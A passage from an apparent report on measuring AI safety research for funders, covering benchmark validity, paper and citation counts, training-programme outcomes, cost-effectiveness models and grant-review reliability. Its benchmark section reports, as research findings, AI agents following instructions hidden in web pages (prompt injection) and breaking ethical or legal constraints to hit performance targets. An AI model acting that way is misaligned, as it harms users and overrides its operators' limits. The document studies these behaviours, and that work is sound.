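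Wang and colleagues also found that one of their own correlations nearly disappeared when they included more models. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that agents good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many papers on benchmarks compare only a handful of models, so their correlations are open to the same doubt.

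Their most encouraging result is that, after they adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to do well on a separate jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so they ought to agree, and the result is evidence about only that property. But it does suggest that AgentHarm measures something real besides knowledge. In a larger group of 41 models, those with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them, as one would expect if developers' choices matter. However, AgentHarm gives an agent credit for safety when it attempts a harmful task and fails, so some of the apparent safety may be incompetence.

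Li and colleagues ran 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents will break ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance target. For the 11 models with complete results, they measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench, at 12%, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

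W slightly overstates the disagreement. Ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them, and including it lowers W. The remaining benchmarks also measure different things, so their rankings can reasonably differ. An agent that refuses to commit fraud may still follow instructions hidden in a web page. A single agent benchmark is therefore a poor measure of agent safety in general. A funder who paid for improvements on AgentDojo would be paying for resistance to prompt injection and, on this evidence, shouldn't expect other safety improvements to come with it.

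### The same questions in a different format

Scores also depend on details that have little to do with the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. He registered the main experiment in advance and collected 60,112 scored answers. Another part of the project compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended versions, by 4.8 percentage points for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy. An AI judge graded the open-ended answers, while a simpler program read the multiple-choice ones, so the difference can't be attributed to the question format alone. This hardly matters to a funder, since a grantee could change the format and the grading method together and report an improvement.

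Gringras was mainly interested in scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model to turn it into an agent. Two of the three scaffolds he tried made almost no difference to measured safety on average. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, at least partly because the splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. The effect varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse under map-reduce, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A company could therefore truthfully report a score for the bare model that is a poor guide to the safety of the product its customers use.

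He also estimated how reliable a single composite safety score would be across the four benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimate was 0.251, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so a composite could be anywhere from worthless to quite good. He built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, a weakness he discusses at length. The finding about map-reduce held up when he left that model out, but an independent replication would still be worth funding.

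The study illustrates how easily construct validity can fail. The questions Gringras originally registered as a test of sycophancy turned out not to measure a safety property. He noticed this, added a proper sycophancy benchmark, and kept the old questions as a control, relabelled as a test of factual recall. If he had stood to be paid for improvement on the registered questions, he would have had a good reason not to examine them so closely.

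### Do developers use them?

A valid benchmark could still have no effect on safety if nobody acts on the results. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks at universities and companies, between November 2025 and January 2026. The interviewees hoped that developers would use their tests to guide improvement and that outsiders would use them to hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether either was happening. One, who had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

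Interviewees in industry said their companies relied on internal evaluations, not published benchmarks, to make decisions. These evaluations drew on deliberate attempts to break the system, records of real use and user feedback. One interviewee thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another worried that good scores could give developers a false sense of safety. An academic who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, and that getting usable labels from them took repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation.

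Five people recruited through the interviewers' networks and social media can't represent the field. Their benchmarks also covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not AI systems escaping human control. Still, before paying anyone to build a benchmark or raise a score on it, a funder can cheaply ask the evaluation teams at a few AI companies whether they run it and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

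## Papers, citations and trained researchers

A funder that distrusts test scores can instead count the papers and trained researchers its money produces. Every area of safety research produces both, including areas with no usable benchmark, and anyone can check a publication list against the public record. Universities have long used such counts to decide whom to hire and promote. Safety funders mostly treat them as supporting evidence in applications and reports, but may rely on them more if money keeps growing faster than the number of people able to read the work.

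### Which papers count as safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, partly to help outside funders avoid duplicating the companies' work. A paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to concern "safe AI development", defined as developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident.

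The three researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to find papers with certain safety terms in their titles on a preprint server, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They ended up with 80 papers and assigned each to one topic, even if it fitted several. The last column below shows the shares recalculated without the largest topic.

| Topic | Papers | Share of all 80 | Share of the other 49 |
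|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | 39% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | 20% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Unlearning of dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | 2% |
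| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0% |

One reason to leave out human feedback is that companies have a commercial incentive to work on its best-known technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed the technique for safety, but it also makes chatbots more useful. Another reason is Ren and colleagues' finding that tests of what people prefer largely measure competence. But the heading also covers scalable oversight, and dropping all 31 papers would discard some central safety work. A company could defend a total of either 80 or 49, and would choose 80 if it wanted to look generous.

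The other rules also affect the count. The definition leaves out research on fixing systems already in use, on making models harder to steal, and on using AI to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A paper led by a university student, with three company researchers as later authors, counts only if the company put it on its website. The title search favours papers with the right words in their titles, which are easy to add. Moving a single paper to model organisms, at the bottom of the table, would double that topic's total. Delaney and colleagues corrected their results in September 2024 because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers.

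A low count is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a company neglects a topic, keeps its results secret, or has not yet written them up. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside support. A funder that looked only at papers would have found one on model organisms and missed an Anthropic team working on the topic. One graduate of the MATS training programme reported being about to join that team in a 2024 MATS survey.

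### Citations

Citations are supposed to correct for the fact that a paper count treats trivial and important papers alike. MATS reports that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. This h-index means that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. Those papers must account for at least 1,369 of the citations, but the figures don't show how the rest are distributed. An h-index almost never falls, and it tends to rise as an organisation grows. If MATS admitted twice as many people and the average quality of their work fell, its h-index would probably still rise.

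Citations also take time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks papers by cohort, and some of its results are below.

| Cohort | Fellows tracked | With at least one paper | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 33.0 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 18.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

The 9.0 fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the 6.0 fellows, and MATS warns against comparing the raw rates. Someone who didn't know the dates might wrongly conclude that the program was declining sharply. A fair comparison would count each cohort's citations the same length of time after it finished, perhaps two years, but by then the funder would have had to decide whether to pay for several more cohorts.

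Even among papers of the same age, citations measure how many researchers found a paper useful for their own purposes, so a method that makes models more capable as well as safer will attract citations from people building products. A funder that adds up its grantees' papers will also count some of them twice, because when a fellow writes a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind, the fellowship programme and DeepMind can both list it.

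"Published" can also mean different things. In the 2024 survey, 68% of MATS respondents had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much informal safety research appears. For an extension programme in spring 2024, MATS reported that 75% of scholars had published results as a paper, a forum post or a codebase, and that 57% of these had work accepted at a conference, which is 43% of all scholars. A forum post can reach the people who need a result months before a conference would, so the stricter figure isn't necessarily the better one. But a funder that paid by the looser definition would encourage researchers to write more forum posts.

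### Where graduates go, and where they would have gone

The share of a training programme's graduates who go on to do safety work seems closer to the goal than a count of papers. In an advertisement for summer 2026, MATS put this share at about 80% of alumni. In another notice for the same programme, it applied the figure only to people who had graduated before 2025. Counting only earlier graduates allows them time to find a job, but it excludes some of the largest cohorts.

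In its 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 graduates of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were working on alignment. That is 56 people out of roughly 157 graduates. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if they all did. People with good news are probably more likely to answer a career survey, so 78% may be too high. MATS said it was also tracing every graduate's job, mostly from public information, which is a better method because it doesn't depend on who replies.

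The 78% also combines two different groups. Employees and interns made up 49% of respondents, and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. Some independent researchers do excellent work, but a person can be in this category without anyone having hired them. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

A 2025 survey of MATS graduates had 123 respondents. MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful graduates were more likely to take part. The published analysis is also inconsistent. Its table places between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, while the text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. According to the text, graduates credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than new skills, but the table shows 32 mentions of skills,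 30 of a stronger résumé and 24 of connections. If the number of safety jobs is fixed and a stronger résumé helps MATS graduates beat other good candidates to them, the programme's placement rate will rise without adding anyone to the field.

Better surveys still wouldn't show how many of these people would have gone into safety research anyway, which is the most important number. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. People selected from such a competitive pool would probably have done well elsewhere. MATS also analysed whether application forms alone could predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, the predictions identified the one who published 72% to 78% of the time. These figures are optimistic because MATS tested its predictions on the same people it used to make them,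 but they suggest that some of the programme's output was already predictable when it admitted the fellows.

Asking graduates to estimate what they would have done without the program doesn't solve the problem. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and those two words cover a very wide range of probabilities. Thirty percent of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend, so they were evidently determined to do this kind of work.

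MATS could make a much better comparison using the waiting list it already has. It put about 63 applicants on the list for summer 2026, and it could find out what those who never got a place are doing two years later. MATS reports that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three earlier cohorts. Admission therefore involves a good deal of luck, and people just above and just below the line are likely to be similar. Suppose 80% of 60 admitted fellows ended up in safety research, compared with 60% of 60 people from the waiting list. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 36. That interval is wide, but pooling several cohorts would narrow it. Some of the rejected applicants would have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would measure the effect of MATS relative to the alternatives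 rather than to no fellowship at all, which is what a funder choosing between programmes needs to know.

### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to put papers, careers and counterfactuals aside as separate measures and express everything in one unit. It commissioned models based on the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to programmes for students. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist who is of average ability for machine learning, is at peak productivity, and works today on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how models withstand deliberately misleading inputs). The expected QARYs from one participant are

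s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) v(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt.

Here s converts the person's role into an equivalent number of research scientists, and a is the person's ability compared with the average. Inside the integral, which runs over a 60-year career, h is time spent on research, v is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for research done later, and k is the probability of still working in AI. The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, multiply the difference by the number of participants, and divide by the cost.

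Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts research in two years and continues until year 60. Without the programme, all of them would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Each participant contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the group contributes 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

This example has no discounting. In the full model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because the modellers think early work in a small field does more to shape it. With that discount, the 58 years of research are worth only

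∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 2.87 years,

and the programme's yield falls from 58 to 2.9 QARYs per million dollars, a twentyfold drop from one assumption.

The next table shows how the estimates for four programmes changed as the modellers added assumptions. Atlas was a 10-day course for high school students, and MLSS was a summer course that the Center has since discontinued. The student group is a composite of several groups at top universities, and the stipends support undergraduates who do safety research.

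| | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $9,000,000 | $330,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| QARYs from costs and numbers alone | 130 | 64 | 180 | 28 |
| After adding career chances and roles | 350 | 90 | 170 | 130 |
| After adding ability and relevance | 3,100 | 340 | 980 | 900 |
| After adding productivity, dropout and discounting | 43 | 6.4 | 50 | 17 |
| Final QARYs per $1 million | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

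The totals change greatly from step to step, but the final ranking per dollar is the same as at the first step. The ranking is less robust than this suggests, because it depends on the discount rate. The student group moves to first place at very high rates, because it includes PhD students who will produce research soon, and drops to joint last at very low rates.

The comparison with paying a researcher directly is more fragile. The modellers estimate that $500,000 would pay for one year of a research scientist's work on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and that this would yield 84 QARYs. They assume that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs, and small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce this to 84. The result is about 170 QARYs per million dollars,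 second only to the stipends. If the scientist is of average ability, the figure falls to 17, and direct funding ranks below the discontinued summer course. One reader who examined the published code asked where the tenfold ability was applied, since every ability setting he could find was 1.

The modellers published the code and warned that most of the inputs were quick guesses, and that two reasonable people could disagree about a topic's relevance by enough to change the result a thousandfold. The relevance weight is an expert's opinion, so a funder using QARYs still has to judge which research matters. QARYs are most useful for finding out what two people disagree about. If a funder paid by the QARY, applicants would have a strong incentive to argue for a higher relevance weight, and little reason to mention the discount rate unless it helped them. A professor counts as ten scientists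 and an engineer as a tenth of one, so a programme could also improve its score by inviting more professors, whatever they did afterwards.

A cruder way to compare organisations is to divide the budget by the number of people who enter the field. Suppose a training camp spends $30,000 per new researcher, and each then works on safety for ten years. Without adjustments, a million dollars buys 333 research years, which looks far better than the student group's 140. Discounting at 20% a year cuts the 333 to about 133, and a three-year delay before the researchers start work cuts it to 68. Two organisations' costs per unit of output are therefore comparable only if both include the same adjustments.

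### Paying by the paper

Researchers in other fields have had strong incentives to publish for much longer. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of laboratories in which nobody cheats. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, and most of the hypotheses are false. If W is its chance of detecting a real effect and e is the effort it puts into rigour, its rate of false positives is

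α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models laboratories in which more careful work means fewer studies. New laboratories are more likely to copy the methods of those that publish more. If laboratories detect 80% of true effects, an effort level of 75 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, the conventional standard in many sciences. When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, it fell towards its minimum of 1, where the false-positive rate is 67%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a fall in effort from 75 to 1 raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36% to 88%. Replication studies slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

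The simulation rewards little besides publication, whereas real employers also read papers and talk to people. Still, AI safety does select for publication to some extent. MATS scores applicants on their publication record and recommends continuing to do so, because that score was the best single predictor of later publications in two cohorts. This is sensible if publications are a good sign of valuable research, but the score's success in predicting publications doesn't show that they are.

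The evidence from real funding schemes is mixed. In the early 1990s, Australia began distributing some university funding by publication count. Linda Butler, in *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (2003), found that the country's share of papers in a major index had risen by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 wealthy countries between 1988 and 1993. She blamed the emphasis on counting. Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström re-examined the case in 2017 with data covering a longer period and concluded that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had improved after the change. Much of the decline Butler reported also came too early for the funding formula to be a convincing cause.

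Cash bonuses for individuals look worse. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), by Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan, compared countries' submissions to the journal *Science*. Where countries had introduced cash bonuses, researchers submitted more papers, but the journal did not accept correspondingly more, and the extra work fell on editors and reviewers. If safety funders paid for submissions or preprints, that work would fall on the few people who can tell good safety research from bad.

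### When papers become cheap to write

All of these studies cover a time when writing a paper took weeks of human work. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues compared scientists who appeared to have started using AI to write with similar scientists who had not. The adopters posted about a third more papers on a preprint server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and over 50% more on servers for biology and the social sciences. Polished prose also stopped being a sign of quality, since among papers that seemed to involve AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published in a journal. The researchers inferred AI use from patterns in the text, and early adopters may already have been unusually productive, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

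AI systems can now produce whole papers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, but many junior safety researchers publish their first papers at them.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, built a simple model of what happens when papers arrive faster than anyone can check them. If a conference has Λ times as much checking to do as it can manage, it checks a share q = 1/Λ of the papers properly and judges the rest by appearances. Let r be the variance of the errors in those quick judgements divided by the variance of the papers' true value. The correlation between scores and true value is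 then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r).

This formula fits a conference that judges every paper partly by checking it and partly by impression. You and colleagues describe a conference that checks some papers fully and skims the others. In that case, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation falls faster. The table shows both versions for r = 1.

| Checking needed, relative to capacity | Share checked | Correlation as published | Correlation if some papers get no check |
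|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

These tolerable-looking correlations leave out how authors respond. In the second part of the model, a researcher spends a share e of their effort on getting things right and the rest on looking good. The payoff is f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e), where f(e) is the reward for sound work and γ is the reward per unit of effort spent on looking good when nobody checks. If f(e) = 2e − e², the best choice is e = 1 − (1 − q)γ/2, or zero if that is negative. With half of all papers checked (q = 0.5) and γ = 1, the researcher puts 75% of their effort into sound work. If AI writing tools triple γ, this drops to 25%. If the extra papers also reduce the share checked to a quarter (q = 0.25), it drops to zero.

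You et al. call this collapse inevitable, but only if checking capacity stays the same while the number of papers soars. They give no measurements of either trend, and the researchers in their model care only about the score. They also argue that AI should help with the checking, for instance by testing whether a paper's code does what its text describes, and this could raise q.

A funder could also penalise authors whose work fails a check, an option the model leaves out. Suppose it checks a quarter of its grantees' papers at random and takes back money in proportion to the effort that went into appearances, at a rate P. The return on looking good falls from (1 − q)γ to (1 − q)γ − qP. With q = 0.25 and γ = 3, a penalty rate of 3 raises sound work from zero to 25% of effort, and a rate of 9 raises it to 100%. A programme the size of the Alignment Project, with one paper from each of its 60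 projects, would need 15 thorough checks. In practice an auditor can observe only whether a result holds up, not the effort behind it, and honest work sometimes fails too. A penalty large enough to deter all padding could also deter researchers from attempting anything difficult.

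## Experts' judgement of what research is worth

A small number of grantmakers still decide where most money for AI safety research goes. They read a proposal, talk to the people behind it and judge what the work could achieve. Their judgement is a proxy, just as a benchmark score is. A funder considering a numerical scheme needs to know how large the errors in that judgement are, because a crude formula could still be more accurate than an erratic judge. Nobody can observe how much the research reduces risk, so researchers have tested whether judges are consistent, whether they agree with one another and whether they can predict results that become visible within a few years.

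### Nine grants and six judges

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers how much nine grants had turned out to be worth. These were all the grants of more than $10,000 that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. They totalled roughly $4.1 million, and the largest was $1,145,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. One of the smaller grants supported two students, at a cost Open Philanthropy estimated at about $159,000.

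The judges were Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one anonymous person. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants. He asked them to estimate the counterfactual value of each grant, not the value of the project it funded.

Each participant spent two to three hours on the task. In an app, they compared pairs of grants and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other, giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the true ratio. They also filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour, and then gave another.

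One participant's answers about three of the grants show how ratios become a scale. The grants went to Ought, which builds tools to help people reason with AI; AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop; and the Oxford group now known as GovAI, which studies the politics of AI. Each midpoint in the table is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product.

| Comparison | Range given | Midpoint |
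|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts compared with Ought | 50 to 200 times | 100 |
| GovAI compared with AI Impacts | 20 to 100 times | 45 |
| GovAI compared with Ought | 100 to 1,000 times | 316 |

The first two answers imply that the GovAI grant was worth about 4,500 times as much as the Ought grant (100 × 45). When the participant compared those two grants directly, the answer was 316 times. The ranges do not resolve the inconsistency, because the low ends of the first two multiply to 1,000, which is the top of the third.

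To get a single scale from such answers, Sempere picks a reference item and takes the geometric mean of every route to it that runs steadily up or down in value. With Ought at 1, this puts AI Impacts at 100 and GovAI at √(316 × 4,472), or about 1,190. GovAI is then about 12 times as valuable as AI Impacts, well below the participant's own range of 20 to 100. Minimising the squared errors in the logarithms of the ratios instead puts AI Impacts at 41 and GovAI at 765, so the choice of method changes the value of AI Impacts by a factor of more than two.

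Sempere was surprised by how often the app and the tree gave incompatible answers for the same person. Five participants used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases (42%) their two 90% ranges did not overlap. If the ranges were well calibrated, each would miss the true value 10% of the time, so two ranges for the same quantity could fail to overlap in at most 20% of cases. The participants were therefore much too confident. Some of the disagreement between ranges may have come from the instructions, which did not make clear whether to estimate a grant's expected value or its actual value.

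Many of the judges assigned most of the value to one grant. Before the discussion, one of them gave GovAI 71% of the total value, though it had received about 10% of the money. Sempere found the estimates after the discussion fairly consistent because the ranges for a given grant mostly overlapped. Overlap is a weak test of agreement, though, when the ranges are so wide. On a scale where the nine grants add up to about 100, the six final ranges for GovAI included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. The widest would overlap with almost any other range, and the judge whose range went below zero thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere considers the convergence only weak evidence of accuracy, since an hour's conversation can spread social pressure as well as knowledge.

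### A forum comment and a founding paper

Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes an earlier exercise in which six researchers, four of whom also took part in the grants experiment, compared the value of 15 pieces of writing. The pieces ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. The exercise expressed each piece's value as a multiple of the value of Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law.

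The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable work was worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable. For Leech, the ratio was about four trillion. Individual researchers were also inconsistent. Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared them directly, he put the ratio at 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent, but one of his ratios still came to either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

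A very wide range isn't absurd in itself. One reader of the study defended a gap of eleven orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. But multiplying such estimates also compounds their errors. If each of the three is three times too high, the result is 27 times too high.

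Sempere had hoped to turn the group's combined opinion into a unit of research value, so that forecasters could predict how the group would value a new project and funders could pay accordingly. The inconsistencies discouraged him, but after the grants experiment he still thought that relative estimates could help with quick evaluations and with finding where people disagree. He calculated that, at 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant, the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate every grant that funders in the effective altruism movement make each year.

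For weightier decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step by which a grant might reduce risk. In his example for GovAI, he assumes a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance of a good outcome because of GovAI. Multiplying the first three probabilities by the five-point rise gives a risk reduction of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere printed half that figure, 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 0.52%, but his published code gives an average of about 0.052, so the reported figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

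His conclusion that the grant was outstanding still holds after both corrections, if one accepts his guesses. The grant cost $430,000. He cites an estimate that a reduction of 0.01 points is worth at least $100 million, which would make even the lowest of these figures worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The mistakes also support his argument for this approach, which is that other people can check the steps. They could not check a hunch that GovAI deserved 71% of the credit.

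### How well grant reviewers agree

Six people and nine grants make a small sample, but other fields of science have far more data. Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and other circumstances. An ICC of 0.75 is conventionally considered good.

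Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65. They also cite figures for single reviewers, which are lower: 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviews helps. If one reviewer has an ICC of ρ, the average of k independent reviewers has

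ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the ICC for a single reviewer is 0.26, a funder would need nine reviewers per application to reach 0.75. In the earlier model of noisy scores, a fund that accepts only its top-scoring applicants loses a share 1 − √ρ of the value it could have had, or about half at an ICC of 0.26, 29% at 0.50 and 19% at 0.65. These are best cases because they assume that whatever reviewers agree on is what the funder wants.

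Better reviewers might not reduce disagreement. Only 3.1% of the disagreement in the Norwegian data came from reviewers' stable habits, such as always marking harshly. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected reviewers chosen for subject expertise to agree more than general panel members, but found that they agreed slightly less. They expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more than better reviewers would, though they expect only small improvements.

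Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on a large European Union fellowship scheme, reports high agreement among experts, who usually worked in groups of three. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* mentions seven earlier studies with ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50, but several of these covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%. When all the applications are good, there is little real difference in quality for reviewers to agree about. Data covering the full range of quality gave ICCs of about 0.6.

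But a competitive fund makes its hardest choices within that narrow band. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed on the top-scoring ones only 33% to 35% of the time. Their scores for the best applications were closer together, but often fell on opposite sides of the funding line. Reviewers seem much better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones.

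### Whether judgement predicts results

Studies of how well review scores predict a grant's output have similar findings. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicants' track records. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that among the best-scoring fifth of applications, scores were poor predictors of which grants would be productive.

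Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such correlations are weak evidence for or against peer review. Most rejected projects never happen, so nobody can compare them with the funded ones. Officials who fund an application with a worse score have a reason, and they often get the applicant to fix the problems reviewers found. Citations are also a doubtful measure of safety research, for the reasons given in the previous section.

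Two attempts to evaluate safety grantmakers' past decisions ran into the same difficulties. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of 23 grants from a fund that mostly supports individuals and small projects. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes choosing grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. Eleven of the grants did as well as expected or better, six fell short, and six, which received 36% of the money, had too little public information to judge. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that what mattered was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, but he could not tell whether they had. He also had no information on the applicants the fund had turned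 down.

The other check covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes. Its staff often attach predictions to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports on 743 predictions that had come due. Their Brier score was 0.217, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The stated probabilities were mostly well calibrated, in that things rated 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. But the staff were not good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, scoring 0.037 on a measure of that skill that runs from 0 to 0.25. They made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might have helped. Their results may also look better than they should, since the person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true.

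Some of the predictions were about other people's opinions, for example that a trusted expert would consider the work "very good" after two years. Ruby (2024) argues in *How do we know that "good research" is good?* that research on aligning superintelligent AI has to rely on this kind of evidence. In most fields, people can tell that research is good because it works, but here they can only ask researchers whose own reputations rest on other researchers' opinions. Reviewers in such a field could consistently agree with each other and still all be wrong.

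### Writing for the grantmaker

Once applicants know that a few people's opinions decide their funding, they have a reason to study those people. An applicant who believes that a fund likes interpretability can describe a project as interpretability, which is gaming, or drop a better idea and do interpretability instead. The change of plan may be entirely sincere, particularly for someone whose last proposal failed, but it does more harm because it changes which research gets done.

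People in the field disagree about whether more money makes applicants more likely to tell funders what they want to hear. Some argue that large sums attract people who will say whatever gets them paid. Others blame scarcity. They argue that each rejection makes applicants less idealistic and teaches them to guess what funders want, so fewer rejections would reduce the guessing and a universal basic income would end it.

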